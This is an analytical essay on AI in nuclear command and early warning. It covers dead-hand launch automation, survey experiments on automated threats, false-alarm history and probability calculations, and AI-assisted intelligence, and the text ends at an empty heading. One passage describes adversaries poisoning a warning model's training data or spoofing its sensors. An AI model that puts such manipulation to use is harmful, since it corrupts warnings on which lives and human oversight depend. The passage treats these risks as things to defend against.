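Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that new weapons were leaving American presidents too little time to respond. They quoted an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might strike six minutes after launch. They also worried that an enemy could use stealthy cruise missiles to disable parts of the command system before the main attack. They thought the president might have to choose responses in advance and leave AI to detect an attack, select from the approved options and direct the reply.

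Lowther and McGiffin considered three alternatives. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike. It could plan to attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike. Or it could place missiles close to its adversaries, so that they faced the same shortage of time and had a reason to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin saw serious drawbacks in all three, but admitted that AI was "no panacea" and that its failures were numerous. They said they mainly wanted the problem of time to be taken seriously, whichever remedy the country chose.

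*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, a follow-up by the same writers in War on the Rocks about five years later, gave a fuller design. Soon after an election, the new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and remind the president of the choice that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons, find the closest scenario and itself authorise the response the president had chosen. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary, hoping to encourage restraint.

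The proposal borrows Perimeter's nickname, but it would be riskier in one important way. Perimeter requires signs that nuclear weapons have exploded, while the American system in automatic mode could launch on warning, after only detecting incoming weapons, with no president to question the warning. An error that would now lead to an emergency conference could lead directly to a launch.

Lowther and McGiffin's main protection against such errors is redundancy. Several differently designed algorithms would perform each function, and a person would have to step in if any of them disagreed. This would catch a fault in only one algorithm, but it would do much less about an error they shared, which is quite possible if they all read the same faulty sensor or learned from the same simulated attacks. The existing cross-check between infrared satellites and radar protects better against shared errors.

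The two authors say their design avoids giving AI decision-making authority. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists report on the original article, summed up the idea as giving AI control over the launch button. Field's description is more accurate for the automatic mode. The president would in effect pre-delegate the launch to a machine, deciding in advance how to respond to a given kind of attack but leaving the software to decide whether such an attack was under way. In a false alarm, the software's judgement would determine whether the planned response went ahead.

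Other specialists soon objected. Less than four weeks after the first article, O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet* that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". The most damaging objection, though, comes partly from Lowther and McGiffin themselves. Their alternatives included a stronger second-strike force (weapons able to survive an attack and retaliate), which they conceded might persuade an adversary that a first strike was not worth the risk. With enough surviving weapons, the president can wait, and the six-minute deadline matters far less.

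They objected that this option meant accepting many American deaths in the first strike, and possibly the loss of the leadership and much of the arsenal. They also thought it would require radical changes to a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years, such as moving land-based missiles from silos to roads and railways. But a quick launch would not stop warheads already in flight. It might destroy some weapons the enemy had held back. Otherwise, automation could save those lives only by deterring the attack, which survivable forces also do. The United States already has such forces in its submarines at sea.

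The danger of decapitation is harder to dismiss, because a submarine that survives still needs someone to authorise its missiles. Successors, airborne command posts and pre-delegation to officers can provide that authority without a machine. These arrangements have their own risks, but a person still judges whether an attack has happened. The case for automation is therefore strongest for a state whose forces are small or easy to destroy, and weak for the United States. In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) recommend stronger second-strike forces because a state confident that it can retaliate has less need to automate.

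### Automation as a threat

A dead hand is meant for defence, but a state attacking another could use the same technology to get its way. Threats to start a nuclear war are hard to believe when the target can retaliate, because carrying them out would be suicidal. Strategists often compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that handing the launch decision to a computer might work in the same way, since a computer doesn't take the consequences into account unless someone programs it to.

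Three survey experiments in the UK, with predictions registered in advance, tested this. The scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Both versions say that British and American intelligence have confirmed the order.

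Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which measured the threat's credibility. They also said whether they would support the UK joining NATO in crossing the line, which measured the threat's effectiveness.

| Sample | Design | Credibility of the automated threat | Willingness to cross Putin's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Each person saw one version | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% |
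| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Each person saw one version, with milder wording | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | Each MP saw both versions, in random order | No difference; about 39% for both | About 9 points lower |

For the milder wording, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because it might have exaggerated the effect. They also used this wording with the MPs. The credibility result still held after the change. Their later article reports a gap of over 13 points in a public sample of more than 1,000 people, apparently the second sample.

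MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat even though, on average, they thought it no more likely that Russia would carry it out. This does not fit the theory well, because automation was supposed to work by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so more inclined to avoid the worst outcome. Or MPs may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to the public. The experiment did not test either explanation.

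The experiment has other limitations. Each MP saw both versions, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for, though Schwartz and Horowitz cite research supporting this design. The automated threat also had a slightly wider trigger, since deploying strike aircraft alone could set it off, and this may account for part of the effect. Most importantly, the researchers told respondents that the system was real and switched on, whereas a government in a real crisis would have to consider whether Putin was bluffing. A state is unlikely to hand over its source code as proof, and if automated threats work, leaders have a strong incentive to claim systems they don't have.

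In the first survey, 42 to 47 per cent of respondents still supported crossing Putin's line, so automation was far from decisive. Respondents also thought an accidental launch was over 13 percentage points more likely under automation, although the MPs did not. That fear might help an aggressor by giving the target another reason to back down. The survey is therefore modest evidence that automation could give an aggressor some leverage. This possible leverage gives potential victims a reason to want a ban on automated launch, but the Lords committee did not mention that reason.

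### A break-even sum

The most obvious risk is a false launch. RAND, an American research organisation, identifies three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war: a false alarm in early warning, the escalation of a conventional conflict near Russia, and a false indication of attack from Russia's Dead Hand system. If Dead Hand could fire without anyone's approval, a war that began this way would be accidental rather than inadvertent.

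A simple sum shows how reliable an automatic system would have to be. The figures are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose the chance of a decapitating strike is 1 in 10,000 a year, and that automatic retaliation halves it to 1 in 20,000. The gain is the difference between the two:

1/10,000 − 1/20,000 = 1/20,000 a year

Over a million years, automation would prevent 50 of 100 expected decapitating strikes. If a false launch were exactly as bad as a decapitating strike, automation would do more harm than good if it caused more than 50 false launches in that time, a rate of 1 in 20,000 a year. If a false launch were twice as bad, the limit would fall to 1 in 40,000.

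It would be very difficult to show that a system met such a standard. Engineers would need about 60,000 years of operation without a false launch to be 95 per cent confident, from its operating record alone, that the rate of false launches was below 1 in 20,000 a year. They could test the system much faster by simulating attacks and false alarms, but the reliability of the result would depend on how realistic the simulations were.

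The calculation omits several things, some of which favour automation. If leaders who trusted the system became less likely to launch on a false warning, that benefit would be added to the benefit from deterrence. If it were also worth 1 in 20,000 a year, the tolerable false-launch rate would double to 1 in 10,000. But this applies only to a system like Perimeter, which waits for explosions, because a system that fires on warning gives nobody more time to find the mistake.

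The calculation also assumes that automation halves the risk, which is generous for a country with submarines at sea. Automation may add little deterrence if an enemy already expects retaliation. If it cut the risk by a tenth instead of a half, the break-even rate would fall to 1 in 100,000.

It also leaves out the harm done when deterrence fails. Automatic retaliation would make strikes rarer, but any that still occurred would be certain to bring a nuclear response and the deaths it would cause. If that response doubled the total harm from a strike, a system that halved the number of strikes would not reduce the overall harm, even if it never fired by mistake.

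A yearly average also hides the effect of timing. A system that leaders switch on only in a crisis has fewer days on which to fail, but on those days sensors may be under attack and communications may break down for other reasons. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch by Perimeter was impossible to know but clearly rose in a crisis. Hackers might also try to set the system off, and an average based on ordinary faults would not include that risk.

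Finally, the calculation covers only one country. If a rival built its own system with the same failure rate, the chance of a mistaken launch would roughly double. If either system launched by mistake, the other would detect a real attack and respond as designed.

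## AI in early warning and the problem of false alarms

A leader deciding whether to launch relies on warnings from other people and machines, and a ban that covers only the launch decision would not change how those warnings are produced. The full NC3 ban that the Lords committee wanted would keep machine learning out of early warning, meaning the satellites, radars and analysis that detect and assess a possible missile attack. Whether this would make a mistaken nuclear war less likely depends on how false alarms arise and how people catch them.

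### How the system produces and confirms a warning

After a run of false alarms had worried Congress, US senators Hart and Goldwater described the American warning system in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Computers compared the infrared signature a satellite detected with those of earlier Soviet launches. Radars were then expected to detect a missile from a nearby submarine within minutes of launch, and one from Soviet territory several minutes after that.

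*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) notes that dual phenomenology requires two systems to reach the same conclusion independently. Each kind of sensor can therefore expose the other's mistakes. A satellite may misidentify something hot or bright as a rocket motor, but radar will find nothing to track. Radar may misidentify falling space debris as a warhead when the satellites have detected no launch.

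In 1980 there was also some duplication in how the data travelled. The satellites and the main submarine-watching radars sent their readings straight to four command posts, at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), Strategic Air Command (which ran the bombers and land-based missiles), the Pentagon and a reserve site. NORAD also sent its analysis of the readings to the other three, so officers there could compare it with the raw data.

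The satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also detected many other things. Duty officers at the command posts held a conference call whenever something needed checking. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine calls in 1979 and the first half of 1980, or nearly seven a day, some of which took place only because operators had moved or adjusted a sensor. Another 147 calls dealt with possible threats to North America, none of which was an attack.

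If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a second kind of call brought in more senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hart and Goldwater listed four such calls in 1979 and 1980. The final stage, a call that included the president, had never been reached by October 1980.

### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

In the early hours of 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Earlier false alarms had been easier to doubt, but this one had the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, according to Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. It looked so realistic because software for testing NORAD's computers with a simulated attack had somehow fed its data into the live warning display.

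In a memo to President Jimmy Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained how officers had found the mistake (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, *NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). The display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but within 60 seconds staff at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the sensors did not support it. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars detected no submarine missiles. In less than six minutes, the officers on the emergency call had concluded that the attack was not real.

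Other accounts make the episode sound more dangerous. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later became defense secretary, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took two phone calls that night, the first reporting about 250 missiles and the second 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which quotes Gates, adds that ten fighters took off and that the president's airborne command post took off without Carter on board.

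Accounts differ on how far the alert went. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) says US bomber and missile forces went on full alert, whereas Brown told Carter that no nuclear force had raised its alert level. A later posting by the National Security Archive says NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six. Brown was writing to reassure the president, so his account may understate how serious the incident was. But he and Gates agree that the lack of any confirmation from the sensors exposed the error.

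The next serious alarm came at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. NORAD said by phone that it had no sign of any launch, but bomber crews started their engines as a precaution. The display cleared and then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's screens showed missiles from submarines.

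The fault was in a 46-cent circuit. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to check that its lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The circuit had begun replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts rejected the data within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. On 6 June NORAD ran the same equipment to find the fault, the false data reappeared, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

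Two other alarms from this period involved real objects. In October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon reported a missile launched from a submarine. Hart and Goldwater attributed this to part of a rocket falling out of orbit. But two days after the alarm, Brzezinski's military assistant had written that further investigation made this look less likely, and that the software should have been able to tell such an object from a missile (Odom (1979), *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*). In March 1980 Soviet forces fired missiles from around the Kuril Islands for training, and the possible paths of one missile covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) says the threat assessment call ended after five minutes, once officials knew the missiles would land in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory.

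GAO, Congress's auditor, thought NORAD could prevent a repeat of the November and June failures. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes a separate test centre, built for $16 million, that would keep simulated attacks away from the live computers. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the November alarm but was turned down for lack of funds. NORAD also stopped using blank attack warnings as test messages and added software to check that each outgoing message matched the original data. GAO was less hopeful about unusual objects and flight paths, since nobody can build a system that covers every exception. Its 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, reported that false events were still occurring.

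### The alarms of 1983 and 1995

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said he had doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. Soviet radars detected no missiles. Petrov made his judgement within minutes, but he could not be certain until the missiles' expected arrival time had passed. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently registered as rocket exhaust on the satellites' sensors.

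On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket launched from the coast of Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but it was large and its early path resembled that of an American submarine-launched missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crew. The warning went to President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated. The alarm ended some minutes later, when tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Specialists still disagree about how close Russia came to launching.

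These false alarms need different remedies. In November 1979 and June 1980 the warning computers showed attacks that the sensors had not detected, so comparing the two exposed the error. In 1983 the satellites themselves were wrong, and the remedy was a second kind of sensor and a sceptical officer. In 1995 the radar correctly detected a rocket, but the operators had not received the foreign ministry's notice of the launch, and better rocket recognition would not have given them that information.

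### Why machine learning is hard to trust here

An early-warning model could learn to tell a missile from a forest fire by training on data from rocket launches, which are plentiful. In the late Cold War the American warning centre received data on up to 600 launches a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big Hole in NORAD*. But no real nuclear missile attack is on record, so the model would have much less basis for telling an attack from a test, a training exercise or a scientific launch.

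Developers can test only part of an early-warning model's performance. They could run it on years of stored sensor data and count how often it raised a false alarm in peacetime. They could not measure how many real attacks it would detect, or be sure that the false-alarm rate would stay the same in a crisis, when both sides would be moving forces, firing test missiles and perhaps jamming each other's sensors.

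One answer is to train the model on simulated attacks, but it may learn to recognise the simulation, including any mistakes its designers made in simulating how an enemy would attack. A model trained on simulations like the one that caused the 1979 alarm, and reading the same display as NORAD's officers, would probably have been very confident that the attack was real. If it had read the satellite and radar data directly, it might have found the error as quickly as the officers did.

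Engineers call a model brittle if it works only within a narrow set of assumptions, and overfitted if it has learned the accidental details of its training examples as well as the general pattern. Wehsener and colleagues list both as complications for early warning. Past false alarms have largely come from events nobody had planned for. In 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack. An adversary can also introduce a new missile that looks different from its old ones, and Mishra and Reiner point out that specialised AI often needs retraining when its environment changes.

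An unfamiliar signal would matter less if models reliably gave it a low confidence score, but many do not. A typical classifier divides its score among the categories it was trained on, so a signal that belongs to none of them can still get a high score for one. An operator who sees "missile, 98 per cent" may not know that the figure is based on ordinary launches in the training data and is a poor guide to whether a strange reflection is a missile. People also make confident mistakes, but the officers in June 1980 could reject the data because it made no sense as an attack, and they could explain why to each other over the phone.

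Deliberate interference, which worried both King and the Lords committee, makes these problems worse. An attacker could spoof a sensor by feeding it false signals, or poison a model's training data. Poisoning could happen long before a crisis and remain hidden until then. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought the risk of poisoning was still high, partly because researchers know little about how and when these models fail. Analysts and leaders may see only the model's output and be unable to tell whether someone has manipulated the data behind it.

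Even suspected interference could be harmful. Wehsener and colleagues warn that poisoned data could lead either to paralysis, because leaders no longer trust any warning, or to inadvertent escalation. Using two kinds of sensor offers some protection, since an attacker would have to deceive both in the same way. There is less protection if one model interprets the data from both, because corrupting that model could be enough.

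### The case for using machine learning

Supporters of AI in early warning can point out that the existing system already produces false alarms, and that many of them come from misidentifying what the sensors detect. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to help the US Space Force reduce false missile tracks. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) says the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Software could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with a large library of real ones. The satellites of 1980 already made simple comparisons of this kind, but a learned model might detect much finer differences. Such a model might have helped identify the sunlit clouds behind the 1983 false alarm, provided that its training examples included something like them.

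Machine learning might also detect a real attack sooner, which would give a president more time to decide. Wehsener and colleagues suggest that it could make early warning faster and more precise, let sensors watch a target for long periods with less supervision, and find patterns across many sources that a person would miss. It could flag unusual activity before a launch, such as nuclear weapons leaving storage. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data.

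The third benefit would be fewer human errors. Duty officers sit through thousands of meaningless indications, and their attention probably wanders at times. They can also become confused, as on 3 June 1980, when an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Hart and Goldwater found "an air of confusion" once officers knew the data were false, and wondered whether they would have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first. Software could check every sensor for faults without tiring, and quickly alert officers to a fault in a particular machine.

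This is a good case for some uses of AI, but the old alarms support it less than they seem to. NORAD responded to the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 with separate test computers, a different message format and software that checked one set of numbers against another, none of which requires machine learning. It could have taken most of these steps earlier if it had had the money or noticed the problem. Mishra and Reiner also say that planners have historically preferred transparent and predictable systems for nuclear weapons, which favours ordinary software.

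The case for using AI is stronger for recognising launches than for judging intentions. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought AI was most useful where the stakes were low, success was easy to measure, real data were available and people could oversee the results. They put early warning among the lower-stakes uses, though they were talking about rule-based programs that combine streams of data. Launch detection meets the conditions on data and measurement fairly well, but deciding that a launch is the start of a nuclear war meets almost none of the four conditions. Similarly, Agahi says AI may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat.

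It would be reasonable to use machine learning as an additional check that can give officers reason to doubt a warning. It would be much riskier to let it replace one of the two independent sources or combine them into a single assessment. Even an additional check could do harm if it misclassified a real attack as a false alarm, or if officers relied on it so heavily that they stopped looking at the raw data.

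### What an alarm means

Suppose that AI did make the system more accurate. A leader would still need to know how likely it was that a particular alarm was real. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the answer:

P(attack | alarm) = (d × p) ÷ [(d × p) + (f × (1 − p))]

Here p is the prior probability, the estimated chance of an attack before the alarm. The detection rate, d, is the chance of an alarm if there is an attack, and f is the chance of an alarm if there isn't one. The numerator covers true alarms, and the denominator covers all alarms.

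The figures in this example are invented. A warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives one false alarm every 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years. If the chance of an attack in any given hour of a calm period were 1 in 10 million, there would be 100 attacks in a billion such hours. The system would detect 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms, so the chance that any given alarm was real would be 99 in 10,099, or about 1 per cent.

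In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might be 1 in 10,000 an hour. A billion such hours would contain 100,000 attacks and 99,000 true alarms, but still only about 10,000 false ones. An alarm from the same system would then have about a 91 per cent chance of being real.

| Chance of an attack in a given hour | One false alarm every | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100,000 hours | About 1% |
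| 1 in 10 million | 1 million hours | About 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 hours | About 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million hours | About 99% |

In calm times, even a tenfold cut in false alarms would raise the chance that an alarm was real only from 1 to 9 per cent. The cut would still be worthwhile because officers would face far fewer false alarms. But most alarms would still be false, and the system's better reputation might make them harder to doubt. Improving the detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent would barely change the chance that an alarm was real.

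An independent second sensor can help much more. Suppose it also detects 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly confirms only one in 1,000 of the first sensor's false alarms. If the system gives a warning only when both agree, the chance that a calm-period warning is real rises from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent, though the system misses about 2 per cent of attacks instead of 1. But if both sensors feed a model with a flaw that makes the second wrongly confirm one in ten of the first's false alarms, that chance falls to about 9 per cent. Keeping the sensors independent can therefore matter more than improving either one.

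Petrov's reasoning also fits the rule. A surprise attack with only five missiles made little sense, so this alarm was much more likely to come from a fault than an attack. The same reasoning would not have helped in November 1979, when the simulated attack was as large as a real one might be.

In a crisis, a 91 per cent chance that an alarm is real means that about one alarm in 11 is false, so a leader who always launched on such an alarm would sometimes start a nuclear war by mistake. The calculation assumes that false alarms are no more common in a crisis than at other times. If jamming, spoofing or unusual military activity made them ten times as common, the chance that an alarm was real would drop from 91 to about 50 per cent.

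According to the National Security Archive, Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that past false alarms could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension, because officials might have been jumpier and launched bombers "or worse". Precautions taken after a false alarm on one side could also raise the other side's prior probability of an attack. In 1980, when journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, an official would not rule it out.

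How leaders interpret a warning therefore depends on how likely they already thought an attack was, and they may have been wrong. If they put the chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000 an hour when it is really 1 in 10 million, they will think an alarm is 91 per cent likely to be real when it is 99 per cent likely to be false. Better sensors would not correct their estimate of the chance of an attack, because it comes from politics and intelligence, including AI-assisted intelligence produced outside nuclear command, control and communications.

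## AI-enabled intelligence from outside the nuclear system

Leaders use satellite photographs, intercepted messages, diplomats' reports and the news to judge, over days or weeks, how likely an attack is. Agencies outside NC3 produce most of this material. The main limit of the case for a ban is that even the full NC3 ban the Lords committee wanted would leave these agencies free to use AI on it.

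Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, thought people already understood the danger of machines launching missiles and could prohibit it fairly easily. He worried more that AI in conventional forces and intelligence would give leaders "false confidence" in what they think they know. The boundary between NC3 and other systems is also hard to draw. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many more ordinary networks and sensors feed or could feed into them. He wrote that the boundary is even less clear in some other nuclear-armed states.

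### From a satellite photograph to an alert

Doubtful evidence can reach a leader as fact, as a hypothetical example shows. Two nuclear-armed states are fighting a border war, and one is watching the other's missile bases.

1. A satellite photographs a base for mobile missile launchers, partly hidden by cloud.
2. An image-recognition model searches thousands of photographs and flags this one. It gives an 80 per cent score to the finding that launchers have left their shelters.
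3. An analyst thinks that if these are launchers, there is a 70 per cent chance that they are leaving for something other than routine training. A language model condenses the analyst's page and 40 others into a short summary, which includes the line "launchers have left their base".
4. An officer tells the leader that the enemy is dispersing its missiles. If so, there might be a 50 per cent chance that it is preparing to attack. It might equally be hiding the missiles because it expects to be attacked.
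5. The leader puts nuclear forces on alert, or orders a conventional strike on the launchers.

The chance that the enemy is moving launchers, for an unusual reason, in order to attack is:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28, or 28 per cent

This assumes that the model's score is a reliable probability, which it often isn't. The leader may still think an attack is close to certain, because at each stage someone passed on the most likely interpretation and left out the doubt. The model's score became a flag that was either present or absent, the summary had no room for the analyst's reservations, and the officer wanted to give a clear answer.

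Doubts were lost in this way long before AI, but AI lets an agency process far more material with fewer people who have seen the original evidence. Shanahan also warns that leaders may not know AI has influenced their picture of events, and that output from a language model used for another purpose may end up in nuclear planning without attribution. He expects AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks without approval for each one, to spread into intelligence analysis. They could remove some of the points at which a person might notice that a doubt had been left out. Shanahan describes how such errors could spread but gives no case in which they affected a nuclear decision.

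### What the US military already does

The first few steps of the example resemble what the United States already does in conventional war. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to use software to search drone video for possible targets. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS.

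The Maven Smart System now combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence on troops, and offers commanders possible targets and courses of action. It gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude, in late 2024. Commanders can use the combined system to list targets of a particular kind, such as radar stations, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

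American forces used Maven in the 2026 war with Iran. US Central Command said it struck 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran* cites a Washington Post report in which three people familiar with Maven said it was helping to find targets and rank them in real time.

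It is harder to establish how much the software contributed. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) quotes an interview in which Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said people would look back on this as the first large-scale combat operation "really driven" by AI, but his company sells the system. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, so the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), summarising a Euractiv article, inferred its importance from the pace of the strikes. Questions about AI grew after a Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, but they are not evidence that AI chose the target. Defense One (2026) cautioned that Claude was only one part of Maven and that some accounts had misunderstood its role.

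Countries other than the United States also use AI to find targets. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions China, Russia, Ukraine and the UK, and suggests that what was new about the Iran war was its scale and pace.

Nuclear uses of AI seem to be advancing more slowly. In a 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, the defence analysts Scharre and Depp said these uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity had continued. A ban confined to NC3 would therefore apply mainly where the Pentagon is adopting AI most slowly. Iran has no nuclear weapons, however, so the war is evidence of how far a military will rely on AI tools, but not of how those tools would affect a crisis between nuclear powers.

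### RYAN and Able Archer

The Soviet Union had earlier tried to detect an attack by collecting large numbers of warning signs. The effort became known as Operation RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". In two secret speeches in 1981, KGB head Yuri Andropov told his officers that their main objective was "not to miss" enemy preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018) published both speeches.

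In February 1983, KGB headquarters sent its stations abroad a list of 20 tasks. Officers had to find out where government leaders would go in a war, how much blood was in blood banks and what church leaders were doing. The National Security Archive judged many of these to be very poor indicators, though watching missile depots might have revealed real preparations. Blood stocks rise and fall for many reasons, so a change in them should hardly alter an estimate of the chance of war.

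The KGB also had a computer model. The fullest official account, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), dates the model's introduction to 1979 and describes its main purpose as identifying situations in which Soviet weakness might tempt the United States to strike first. The model used more than 40,000 weighted data items, and more than 200 KGB employees entered new data, according to passages quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. Jones, Blanton and Harper's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015) cites the board's finding that by 1984 the model's estimate of Soviet power was 45 per cent of American power.

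Military and economic specialists developed the model, and nothing suggests that it learned from data as modern systems do. But its users faced a similar difficulty. A figure of 45 per cent depended on thousands of judgements about which factors mattered and how much, even though it looks like a measurement. Even if the figure was right, users could not tell from it whether the United States intended to attack.

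The people supplying the data had their own doubts. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for Britain, said he never believed in the threat. Officers at his station ignored the requests until they realised that Moscow was serious. In the summer of 1983 they sent reports that he later thought might have increased the alarm. Because Moscow had asked for signs of an attack, its officers abroad had an incentive to report them.

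In November 1983, the NATO exercise Able Archer 83 rehearsed the change from conventional to nuclear war. It included new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and some American aircraft left their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. According to Jones and colleagues, helicopters moved Soviet nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them.

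Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief for US air forces in Europe, had to advise his commander on whether to respond. He knew that fighter-bombers in East Germany were arming and would be ready to take off within 30 minutes. He thought this was probably a reaction to the exercise and not enough evidence to raise the real American alert. A report issued on 2 December, after the exercise had ended, added that the Soviet alert had included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Perroots later wrote that the two reports together were "much more ominous", and that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known everything at the time. His account appears in an official State Department history posted by the National Security Archive.

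A modern system for combining intelligence might have put those reports together within hours. That could have led American commanders to raise their own alert, which might have confirmed Soviet fears. Perroots would also have needed to know that Soviet officials might see the exercise as cover for an attack, which faster analysis of Soviet military movements alone would not have shown him. Gordievsky later said that analysts in Moscow expected a Western attack to come from the same alert level that NATO was simulating.

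### How close the danger was

In their 1984 estimates, American intelligence analysts found no sign that Soviet leaders feared an imminent conflict, and dismissed their talk of war as propaganda. Six years later, the advisory board concluded that the fear was probably genuine and that the assessments given to the president had understated the risk. A CIA (1997) study also considered genuine fear the more likely explanation.

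The historian Miles (2020) makes the case against in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, using archives from across the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. He argues that RYAN was still little more than a research project in 1983 and that Warsaw Pact officials watched Able Archer calmly. Many Russian memoirs and histories treat the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner that September as the most dangerous event of the period and do not mention Able Archer.

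Both sides cite the same remark by Andropov. In July 1981 he told the head of the East German secret police that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". Miles quotes this as evidence that Andropov thought American leaders understood the risks. The National Security Archive also quotes his next sentence, "Maybe I am wrong", and takes the conversation as a sign that he considered an attack possible.

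There is good evidence that some Soviet officials were worried. After the exercise, defence minister Dmitry Ustinov publicly complained that NATO manoeuvres were becoming hard to tell apart from preparations for an attack. Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces, recalled that his unit and others went on combat alert. But the National Security Archive, which argues that the war scare was real, found no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch. If Miles is right about RYAN, the computer model probably did not cause the alarm. The board may have relied heavily on Gordievsky for its description of the model, so its claim that Soviet leaders depended on the model is uncertain.

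The board's criticism of the 1984 estimates is useful even if its view of Soviet fears was wrong. It objected that analysts had defended one strong conclusion and explained away contrary facts. It wanted them to set out each plausible interpretation, how likely it was, and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Even a small chance that the Soviet Union feared an attack might then have justified making an exercise less provocative. A language model that reduces 40 reports to a single conclusion would repeat the analysts' mistake. A model could also help analysts avoid that mistake if they asked it for the best case for each of several conclusions.

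### When two reports have one source

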